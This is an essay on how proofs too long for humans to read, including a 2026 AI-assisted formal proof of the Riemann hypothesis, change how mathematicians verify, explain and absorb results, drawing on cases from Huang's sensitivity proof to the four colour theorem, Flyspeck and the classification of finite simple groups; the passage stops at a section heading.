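# How AI-generated proofs too long for people to read could change the way mathematicians check, share and teach mathematics

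## How mathematicians come to accept and understand a theorem

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms, definitions and results that mathematicians already accept. A statement with a proof is called a theorem, while one that people suspect is true but have not proved is a conjecture. Mathematicians have nearly always written natural-language proofs, which mix prose with symbols and are meant for other people to read. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise logical language so that a computer can check it.

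Until recently, people wrote formal proofs slowly, and mostly for theorems they already understood. That changed in 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge used the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many regard as the central problem of number theory, and released the proof as some seventeen million lines of code with a four-page note. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that volunteers confirmed the proof by computer within a day, though nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers. Whether such a result lacks anything depends on what mathematicians normally do with a proof after someone finds it.

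### The life of a short proof

In late 2012 Hao Huang, then a postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, heard about the sensitivity conjecture over lunch with the mathematician Michael Saks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages* (2019), he was obsessed with it from then on.

The conjecture concerns Boolean functions, rules that turn a string of bits (zeros and ones) into a single bit. For example, a bank might decide on a loan from a form of yes/no questions. If there are exactly seven answers on a completed form that would each reverse the decision if changed alone, the function has sensitivity seven at that form. The sensitivity of the whole function is the largest such number over all possible ways of completing the form. Computer scientists have many other measures of how complicated a Boolean function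 is, and they had shown that these all stay within a fixed power of one another. Sensitivity was the one measure for which they could not prove this. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that it also stays within a fixed power of the others, but nobody could prove it for nearly thirty years.

In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial turned the problem into a question about an n-dimensional cube. Each corner of the cube is a string of n bits, and two corners are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The question is whether, when more than half of the corners are chosen, some chosen corner must have many chosen neighbours. Exactly half is not enough, since no two corners with an even number of 1s are neighbours, and these make up half of the cube's corners. Huang proved that if even one more than half are chosen, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours, which implies the sensitivity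 conjecture.

His argument, with a simplification that another mathematician found within days, fits in a paragraph. It uses a table A with a row and a column for each of the 2ⁿ corners. An entry is 0 if the two corners are not neighbours and 1 or −1 if they are, with the signs arranged so that on every square face of the cube three edges have one sign and the fourth has the other. When A is multiplied by itself, the two routes between opposite corners of a face contribute opposite signs and cancel. This leaves only the number n along the diagonal, one unit for each neighbour. So A² is n times the identity, and whenever a nonzero vector x satisfies Ax = λx, λ must be √n or −√n. Because the diagonal of A is zero, the two values occur equally often, so the vectors with Ax = √n·x form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹. The vectors that are zero outside the 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 chosen corners form a space of dimension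 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. These dimensions add up to more than 2ⁿ, so the two spaces share a nonzero vector x. At the corner where the entry of x is largest in size, √n times that entry equals a sum, with signs, of the entries at chosen neighbours. No term in the sum is larger in size than the entry itself, so the sum has at least √n terms, one for each chosen neighbour.

A reader can verify every line of this proof without learning how Huang found the signs. He had started to think about tables of this sort in 2013 and made no progress for five years. In 2018 he thought of using an old theorem of Cauchy's about parts of a matrix, and in June 2019, while writing a grant application in a Madrid hotel, he saw that changing some signs would complete the proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that the published literature concentrates on successful proofs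 and leaves out most of the process behind them. Mathematicians pass that part on in conversation. At the lunch with Saks, Huang got both a problem and an experienced colleague's judgement that it was worth years of trouble.

In July 2019, Huang put a preprint with a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture on his home page. He was due to speak about it at a conference in Zurich that month, according to *Mathematician to present a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2019). The proof took up about a page and a half (Institute for Advanced Study, *Former IAS Scholar Resolves Sensitivity Conjecture in Simple Concise Proof*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that roughly 99 per cent of such announcements are wrong or too complicated for outsiders to judge quickly, but he read Huang's proof in half an hour and trusted it because he had understood it.

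Readers used the comments under that blog post much as they would a seminar, to ask questions and improve the argument. Martin Roetteler could not see why the argument still worked when Huang's table has quite different eigenvalues (the numbers λ above) from the ordinary table of the cube. Ashley Montanaro replied that the argument needs them to be different. Another reader showed that there is essentially only one way to choose the signs. Shalev Ben-David, a former student of Aaronson's, found the simplification that avoids Cauchy's theorem. Aaronson reported in *Archive for July, 2019* that by the end of the month Donald Knuth had posted a version that fleshed out Ben-David's argument. In comments, readers can ask about whatever confuses them in a preprint, which its author often cannot predict.

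Refereeing had little to add to a proof this short. Huang told The Emory Wheel that an expert can tell in ten minutes whether such a proof is correct, but that 100 pages can take months or years. Referees can matter a great deal for long proofs. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, questions from Nick Katz during the refereeing exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor needed a year to repair. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, tells that story and warns that it is exceptional. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors interviewed by the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen said that a paper's importance is judged quickly and its correctness is then checked slowly, but that the check does not guarantee the paper is correct. Papers also leave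 out steps, and Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) points out that the referee has to decide subjectively whether enough of them are included.

Other mathematicians then use the theorem. Aaronson noticed that Huang's result settled a conjecture he and three co-authors had made about guessing whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. It showed that a randomised algorithm that guesses correctly for even slightly more than half of all n-bit strings must read about √n bits, where the best earlier bound was about log n. Ben-David used Huang's result to tighten the known relations between several other measures. Such uses also test the theorem, because a false theorem tends eventually to produce a contradiction. Claire Mathieu, of the French National Center for Scientific Research, expected every master's-level combinatorics course to teach the proof that autumn,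 in a single lecture.

Mathematicians take a long time to understand most theorems. Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a technique in set theory, in the early 1960s, and at first hardly anyone understood it. Other mathematicians recast it in algebraic terms, connected it with familiar ideas in logic and generalised it, and graduate students now routinely learn it.

### What a computer checks

A small theorem is enough to explain formal proof: *for every natural number n there is a prime p with p ≥ n.* To prove it, let m = n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n, and let p be a prime factor of m. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!, so it would also divide m − n! = 1, which is impossible.

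People who read this proof fill in several steps without noticing, such as that every number above 1 has a prime factor, or that a number which divides two others divides their difference. A formal proof includes every such step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof as a list of formal statements, in which each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in that form.

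Proof assistants make it practicable to write something equivalent. A proof assistant is a program in which people, or AI systems, write formal proofs, and the one behind most of the 2026 results is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. In a version that DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, print, the theorem above begins:

`theorem primes_unbounded (n : Nat) : ∃ p, Prime p ∧ p ≥ n`

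The line means that for any natural number n, there is a prime p that is at least n. The proof below it is mostly a series of "tactics", commands that make Lean search for the next few steps. It doesn't matter if the search is clumsy or inscrutable, because the kernel, the small core of the program, accepts or rejects every step it finds by fixed logical rules. Nobody starts from bare axioms. Mathlib, a shared library that a community of mathematicians maintains, already contains the definition of `Prime` and thousands of proved facts that a new proof can cite.

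Formal proofs are still much longer than prose proofs. The paper on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers with few distinct sums, has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas. DeDeo and Duede counted at least 910 declarations in the Lean version, which Terence Tao and collaborators wrote in 2023 as an organised project. Autoformalisation instead uses AI to translate a natural-language proof into a formal one.

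If the kernel accepts a proof, then the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms behind it. Anyone can rerun the check and have Lean list the axioms, which takes minutes. This guarantee is very strong, but it doesn't cover whether the formal statement means what people intend. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The definition of "prime" mistakenly ruled out every number, so the machine had correctly verified a statement that applied to no numbers. Mathematicians guard against such mistakes by trying their definitions on test cases, which makes them more confident but never certain that the definitions are right.

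A formal check of a theorem also doesn't show that any particular prose argument for it is correct. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty proof of the theorem about primes above, in which someone multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds one, and concludes that the result is prime. It need not be, since 5! + 1 = 121 = 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it, but to test the faulty argument someone has to formalise that argument and see where it fails.

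Fukui used the proof checker Lean to check a paper of about sixty pages that claimed to show that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer had thought the paper almost certainly contained an error, but declined to look for it and suggested Lean instead. Over the following months, with AI agents doing most of the typing, Fukui had to add a separate hypothesis that certain polynomials never take square values. The manuscript had relied only on these polynomials not being squares themselves, which is not enough. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from the added hypothesis, which nobody has proved.

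### The argument of 1979

Long before program verification was practical, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that it would never matter. Program verification is the attempt to prove formally that software does what its specification demands. Its advocates wanted programming to become more like mathematics, but De Millo and colleagues replied that these advocates misunderstood mathematics.

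"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a proof as a message. In its account, a mathematician who has a proof looks for someone to listen to it. If friends are unmoved, a wise mathematician reconsiders the proof. If they like it, a draft circulates, then referees read it, and then a wider public does. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, and each version adds to the general confidence. People generalise the theorem, use it in other proofs and find connections to other fields. The community regards the theorem as established only after enough of this has happened. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year. Very few become established, and simple, attractive ones have the best chance.

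Formal verifications cannot circulate among mathematicians in this way because they are long and shallow. Nobody sketches one on a napkin or stops a colleague in the corridor to explain it, so nobody rephrases it, generalises it or catches its mistakes. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a machine and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer could only accept the result on blind faith or reject it. They therefore concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

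One of their own examples doesn't fit this well. An American and a Japanese team had announced contradictory results about a homotopy group (an object in topology), each with a proof full of calculation. The teams exchanged proofs, and each had every motive to find an error in the other's, but neither could. A third team then obtained the American result, and the Japanese team withdrew to think. De Millo and colleagues tell the story to show that a proof alone settles little, but it also shows that the social process can fail on long calculations, where a mechanical check would help most.

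Letters replying to the article were published that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many of the correspondents were delighted with the article, but Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem's correctness is not decided by a general election. W. D. Maurer answered the article point by point. He wrote that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, yet people trust the compiler, and a verifier could earn the same trust. He divided correctness into an informal part, whether the specification is what we want, and a formal part, whether the program meets it, and held that neither is worth much without the other. To the objection that formal proofs would be unimaginably long, he replied that they can cite known results, as ordinary proofs do, and estimated that they would be ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary ones. Judging by the count for the Freiman–Ruzsa proof,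 his estimate was about right.

Maurer recalled leaving a colleague's office puzzled about why a certain sorting program eventually stops. He thought of the answer a mile down the interstate and rushed back to tell his colleague. De Millo and colleagues replied that the story supported their own argument, because the program was short and interesting, and no one would drive back to discuss a company's fixed-assets software.

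Thirty years after the 1979 paper, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, and to verified compilers. They accepted that mathematics is social but denied that formal checking conflicts with this. Following the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, they separated two functions that proofs had always combined, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A computer could do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. Lipton's own 2019 article, *A Polemical Overreach?*, takes its title from a complaint about the 1979 paper. A colleague of the editor Harry Lewis made the complaint when Lewis chose the paper for an anthology of classics.

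The advocates of verification have won the argument over whether people would believe formal proofs they had not read. De Millo and colleagues correctly predicted that people would not read these proofs, but people believe them anyway because they trust the kernel, which anyone can run, and the formal statement, which is short enough to argue about. But Maurer had also said that formalisation should come last, after people have a good informal understanding of the theorem and its proof. The 1979 defence of verification assumed that somebody would understand a proof before a machine certified it.

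### Understanding as the measure

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston responded to a proposal by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn to label speculative mathematics and keep it apart from rigorous proof. Thurston thought they were using the wrong measure of success, and wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think about mathematics more clearly, not when they meet a production quota of theorems. In his view, few people in the quarrel over the computer proof of the four colour theorem doubted that the theorem was true, but they wanted a proof they could understand.

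For Thurston, understanding mathematics involves much more than following deductions. His example is the derivative from school calculus, which can be thought of as the slope of a tangent, a speed, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what appears under a microscope of ever higher power. He remembered learning each of these separately and working to reconcile it with the others. The differences between them start to vanish when they are all translated into exact formal definitions, but working mathematicians use those differences when they think.

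This is also why mathematicians share so much by talking. According to Thurston, a mathematician can often explain a significant new proof to a colleague in the same subfield in minutes. Explaining it to a room of such colleagues takes an hour's lecture, and writing it down takes fifteen or twenty pages, which they need hours or days to read. Two people at a blackboard draw, gesture and make sound effects, and the listener can interrupt, so the speaker spends time on what the listener needs explained. A lecturer is more formal and has a plan to get through. A writer has to translate ideas into symbols and logic, which the reader then has to translate back.

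How long a proof takes to explain depends on what the listener already knows. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts. Other parts took two minutes for analysts and an hour for topologists, and neither group was ready for many of the rest. His earlier papers on foliations had left out the background readers needed, and he came to think this had contributed to mathematicians leaving the field. He thought that much of mathematical knowledge lives in the community of people who think about a topic, and that documents only support it.

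Thurston thought that people are poor at checking formal details but good at sensing where an argument is weak, so the reliability of mathematics comes mostly from critical thought about ideas. His example was Wiles's proof, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. They were right in the end, but their intuition had not revealed a gap that took a year to fix, so the case supports careful checking at least as well as it supports intuition. Thurston's evidence comes largely from his own career in geometry, and he conceded that in more algebraic fields written documents may come much closer to containing the field's knowledge.

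Thurston called the effort to formalise mathematics by computer very worthwhile and expected interactive programs to become part of the ordinary mathematician's equipment, but he judged formal proofs "for the present" out of reach and mostly irrelevant. They are no longer out of reach. Whether they are mostly irrelevant is still an open question, and younger mathematicians have returned to his views on it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student at Bonn who opposes the use of such models on environmental and ethical grounds, wants the profession to define itself by human understanding and give credit accordingly.

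### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, turned Thurston's thesis into something closer to a flow chart. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians which he published in August, asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. His first attempt is to solve as many as possible. That would reward the wrong proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that arrive in every mathematician's inbox, so he adds that the solutions must be verified. A verified proof may still be one that nobody can explain, and he adds a further requirement, and so on, until he has a chain of five stages:

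- *Generation*: someone, or some system, finds a proof.
- *Verification*: people or a proof assistant establish that it is correct.
- *Exposition*: somebody explains it clearly to others.
- *Digestion*: other mathematicians accept the result, absorb it and use it in their own work.
- *Canonicalisation*: the field restates the result in its natural generality, replaces the first proof with the right one, and moves it into textbooks and the standard toolkit.

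Generation was the only explicit goal. Tao argues that mathematicians could leave the others unstated because the goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, attracted collaborators and trained students. Huang's theorem went through the first four stages in about two months, and the stages were hardly distinguishable because checking the proof and understanding it took the same half hour. With a long formal proof, checking and understanding become separate tasks. Tao considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage, and he notes that AI systems owe their mathematical ability to it because they learned from theories that people spent centuries organising. Authors can help readers digest a proof by writing well and describing their false starts, but they cannot digest it for them.

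Tao finds that AI-written mathematics has nearly flawless grammar and formatting but spends too long on trivialities and too little on the parts that are new. He expects it to improve, but he worries more that it could become too smooth. When people write up a proof, the places that gave them trouble tend to show, through signs such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a sudden change of notation, or a paragraph that was obviously rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and distinguishes it from artificial friction, such as typos and bad organisation, which helps nobody. Natural friction shows readers where to slow down and passes on some of the field's tacit knowledge. Polish that removes both kinds makes the hard step look just like the routine ones, so the text becomes hard to learn from even though it is easy to read. As evidence, Tao reproduces a page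 of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in annotations he made in frustration when he was younger. By struggling through such papers he learned how Bourgain thought, and in time he sought them out.

That is one exceptional reader's memory, and many students must have struggled with Bourgain's papers without ever understanding them. Huang's page-and-a-half proof is easy to read, and people learned from it at once. Length probably explains the difference. A reader can give every line the same attention in a proof that takes half an hour to read, and can ask the author about the signs.

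## The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: proofs that referees could not check by hand

Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England in 1852 when he noticed that four colours were enough, according to Robin Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. The four colour theorem extends this to every map whose countries are each in one piece, where countries must have different colours if they share a stretch of border, not just a point. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer for a part that nobody could repeat by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson used computers to prove the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls. Twelve referees spent years on the proof but could not certify it.

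### Reducing every map to a finite list

Mathematicians turn a map into a graph by drawing a dot for each country and joining two dots if the countries share a border. Extra lines can only make colouring harder, so mathematicians need only colour graphs in which every region is a triangle. Suppose some such graph needs five colours, and take the smallest. If we remove one dot, four colours are enough for the rest, and the difficulty is to put the dot back without using a fifth colour.

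A dot with three neighbours always has a colour free. Four neighbours might use up all the colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around the dot. In 1879 Alfred Kempe proposed starting at the red neighbour and following every path through red and green dots. If no path reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along the paths turns the red neighbour green, and the missing dot can be red. If a path does reach it, that path and the missing dot form a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Paths of blue and yellow dots from the blue neighbour can't cross the loop, so swapping blue and yellow along them turns the blue neighbour yellow, and the missing dot can be blue.

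Each of these graphs has a dot with at most five neighbours, so Kempe had only the case of five left to prove. He handled it with two swaps at once, but eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that the swaps can interfere with each other.

Later mathematicians replaced the troublesome dot with larger patches of the graph, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it, usually because swaps like Kempe's can adjust any colouring of the rest of the graph until it extends over the patch. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable list of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem. Mathematicians use computers to check reducibility because a ring of 14 dots around a patch already has about 200,000 essentially different colourings.

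To show that their list was unavoidable, Appel and Haken used a method that Heinrich Heesch had suggested. They gave each dot a charge of six minus its number of neighbours. These charges always add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby dots by fixed rules that kept the total the same, so at least one dot had to end up with a positive charge. Finally, they had to show that every such dot has a configuration from the list close by.

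The 1976 list had 1,936 configurations, according to Yu and Jia's *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025). The version in Appel and Haken's 1989 book had 1,482, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). The computer needed more than a thousand hours, according to the encyclopaedia article *Four color theorem*, and people had to check by hand over 400 pages of argument that the list was unavoidable.

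### Tymoczko's challenge

Thurston remembered few people doubting the theorem itself, but some specialists doubted the proof. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) wrote in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that mathematicians had still not fully accepted the proof, for two reasons. The first was that nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, which Robertson and his colleagues were prepared to regard as a necessary evil. They were more disturbed by the second, that the human part was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

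The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had raised a more general objection in 1979. It rests on the idea of a surveyable proof, which Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein. People must be able to recognise and reproduce a surveyable proof, though it need not be short or easy. Tymoczko observed that mathematicians accepted the four colour theorem although no one had surveyed its proof. Their evidence for one essential step was that a machine had run and reported success, which resembles experimental evidence. He concluded that calling the result a theorem changes what "proof" means.

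Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had found a new way to check a proof of the usual kind. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that people trust these partly because they know from experience that the person or machine doing them is reliable.

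The history mostly supports the replies. Robertson and colleagues worried most about the part of the proof that people were supposed to check, whereas others had already rechecked the reducibility calculations with different programs and computers. But even a more reliable check would not explain why four colours are enough.

### A shorter list and a formal proof

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof, mainly for their own peace of mind. They soon gave up, because checking reducibility alone would have meant typing in descriptions of about 1,400 graphs. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to work out their own proof by the same general method, which took them a year. Their proof used 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, compared with more than 300 rules in Appel and Haken's.

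Robertson and colleagues also wrote out the long argument for unavoidability in a form a computer could read. They estimated that a person could check it by hand in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. The proof was still not fully formal, because readers had to trust the programs and the prose that connected them.

Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, closed that gap in 2005 with a formal proof based on the 633 configurations, written in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. He wrote the checking programs inside Coq and proved that they did what the argument required, so the kernel checked both the calculation and the surrounding mathematics.

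### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use for oranges, in which the balls fill π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Infinitely many other arrangements are equally dense.

Hales and Ferguson cut space into cells around the balls, which reduced a claim about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. The neighbours in any counterexample would form a planar graph with a long list of special properties. One program produced an archive of all such graphs, over 5,000 in total. Another used linear programming, a standard method for handling many linear constraints at once, to show that no actual balls could realise any of them. A third proved the inequalities needed along the way. It used interval arithmetic, which replaces a number with a range that is certain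 to contain it, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π, so that rounding errors can't produce a false result. The text came to about 300 pages.

John Conway thought the problem was the proof's length, not the computer. He told a reporter, in an article reprinted as *Sphere Packing Problem*, that a long proof is weaker than a short one because it has more places for a mistake. He guessed that somebody would find a very short proof based on different ideas.

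The editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit the paper and assigned twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were "99 percent" certain it was correct, according to Science (2005). They had checked many specific assertions and found each one essentially correct, but there were far too many to check them all. In *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), the editor Henry Cohn explained that the referees thought the proof seemed to work but lacked the time and energy to verify everything. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they "became exhausted and quit".

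The *Annals* published an abridged version of the proof in November 2005, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof*, and the full version appeared elsewhere in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors had planned to print a caveat with the paper but dropped it, according to experimentalmath.info. They instead adopted a general policy, which is stated on the *Annals of Mathematics*' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors have guarded against error. The London Mathematical Society has a similar rule for its journals and asks authors for "transparent surveyable code".

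Twelve people working for four years probably examined this proof more closely than referees examine most papers. Unusually, they put a figure on their remaining doubt.

### Flyspeck

Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty. In January 2003, frustrated by the delay and hoping to bypass the referees, he announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, which contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". In Munich, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow made the first major contribution by verifying the program that listed the graphs. After a conference in Hanoi in 2009, the project grew into a large international collaboration. The team finished in August 2014, after an estimated twenty work-years and about half a million lines of code. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the official account, has 22 authors.

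Most of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is written in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel has a few hundred lines of code, ten rules of inference and three axioms. Anyone can check the main part on a laptop in about five hours. Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second group later repeated that calculation with identical results.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious error in the main estimate, the hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in the old graph-listing program that happened not to affect its output in 1998. The referees were right to be confident in the theorem, since none of these mistakes made it false, but the mistakes also justified their refusal to certify every detail.

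However, the team formalised a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales divides people who formalise proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who rebuild it, and he counts himself a revisionist. When he tried to write out the 1998 argument in full, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to cut up space, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. Hales adopted it and set out the new proof in a book. Each week he asked whether it would help the project more to improve the mathematics or to formalise what he had, and until shortly before the end the answer was always to improve the mathematics. Hales and his colleagues therefore say they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code.

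People also had to check the connection between two parts of the formal proof. Bauer and Nipkow had worked in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. Someone translated the statement of their result into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof takes it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

### What people learned from the two proofs

Nobody learns much from the lists themselves, and Inoue and colleagues write that no human needs to look at their own, longer list. Mathematicians could, however, understand and reuse the methods. Every later correct proof of the four colour theorem relies on Kempe's colour swaps, although Kempe's own proof was wrong. Steinberger (2009) proved the theorem again in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, using 2,822 configurations of an especially simple kind. An inequality from the new Kepler proof also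 settled two other problems about balls, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture.

Gonthier developed a set of commands for his formal proof of the four colour theorem, and people later used them to formalise the odd order theorem, a major result in algebra. Flyspeck adopted a version of these commands and Gonthier's way of representing graphs. But its contributors mostly proved lemmas only as generally as they needed, and Hales thinks the material needs more work before others can easily use it. In the following years, Lean users built up Mathlib as a library for general use.

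Inoue and colleagues gave a new proof of the four colour theorem in 2026 that allows a program to colour graphs faster. The earlier proofs guarantee one reducible configuration in a graph, so a program that follows them removes one at a time, and its running time grows with the square of the number of dots, n. The new proof guarantees a number of separate reducible configurations proportional to n. A program can remove them together, which cuts the total time to roughly n log n. The team found the configurations by searching "flat" parts of graphs, where every dot has six neighbours and which earlier proofs had ignored. Their list has 8,202 configurations. They hope to use the same structure to colour graphs on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

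They did not produce a formal proof. The calculations are so large that they needed a fast programming language, C++, and a formal proof would require a proof assistant that already supported C++. Two decades after Gonthier's formal proof of the same theorem, they still chose to write a proof that people could read and verify, apart from running the programs. They also asked Google's AI model Gemini to check the paper.

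Formal checking ended reasonable doubt about whether the two theorems were true, but much of the unease remained. Even after helping to find the 1997 proof, Thomas wrote that the four colour theorem was "not yet fully understood". Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he still wanted a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about it (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026). Such a proof may not exist. A simple statement can be true because thousands of separate cases all happen to work out, and there may then be no shorter explanation.

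In both proofs, though, people had devised the strategy before a computer worked through the cases. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* points out that when a proof has a clear strategy, a mistake in one step is more likely to be fixable. Hales could repair the main estimate because he knew what it was for, and when Marchal offered a better way to divide space, Hales could see where it fitted into the proof. Yu and Jia worry that proofs from AI systems may lack the hierarchy of lemmas and main ideas that lets people summarise even very long human proofs. For some of the formal proofs of 2026, a machine had found the strategy as well as checked the cases, and mathematicians had to work out the strategy from the code.

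## The classification of finite simple groups: a human proof too long for one reader

People wrote every line of the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and no one has read all of it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) estimates the proof's length at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. For decades other mathematicians relied on the theorem because they trusted a small circle of specialists, who worried that they would die before anyone could replace them.

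### What the theorem lists

A group is a collection of transformations that includes the result of doing any two of them one after the other, and the reverse of each one. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. There are 24 because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations.

Most finite groups break down into smaller ones. Mathematicians divide a group by a suitable smaller group inside it, called a normal subgroup, to get another group. Repeated division breaks the group of a cube's 24 rotations into three groups of two elements and one of three, and these pieces are the same however one divides. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, form a group that can't be broken down, which mathematicians call a simple group. Simple groups are to finite groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers,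 although the same simple groups can often combine to form different groups.

According to the classification, every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular seven-sided polygon
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
- a group of Lie type, from one of sixteen infinite families built over finite number systems
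- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of these families

Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965. The largest of the 26, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The hardest part of the classification was proving that there are no other sporadic groups beyond these 26.

### How the proof grew

In 1954 Richard Brauer promoted a strategy that starts from involutions, elements that have no overall effect when applied twice, such as a half-turn. The centraliser of an involution consists of every element in the group that commutes with it, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Group theorists suppose that some simple group is missing from the list and consider the smallest such group. The centraliser of an involution is smaller than the whole group, so its simple pieces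 must be on the list. They then try to identify the whole group from the centraliser and show that it was on the list after all. Centralisers can take a great many forms, and different forms need different arguments.

None of this works unless the group contains an involution. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every noncyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements, and therefore contains an involution. Their proof took 255 pages, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) says it led to many other long proofs. Thompson later published a 410-page paper in six parts, and Daniel Gorenstein and Koichiro Harada published one of 461 pages.

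Feit and Thompson worked together during a special year on group theory in Chicago in 1960–61. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) describe how the friendships of that year grew into a network of more than a hundred contributors with nobody in charge. Gorenstein came closest to managing it. In the early 1970s he proposed a sixteen-step plan, and people took up problems because they were part of the plan, or dropped a problem when they learned that a colleague was already working on it.

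Nobody is sure how long the proof is. Around 1980 Gorenstein estimated 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 he and his co-authors had raised this to between 10,000 and 15,000, and the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives about 20,000. The estimates differ partly because they depend on which papers are counted. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take the vagueness of Gorenstein's figures as a sign that even he did not have a complete overview of the proof.

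### An announcement two decades early

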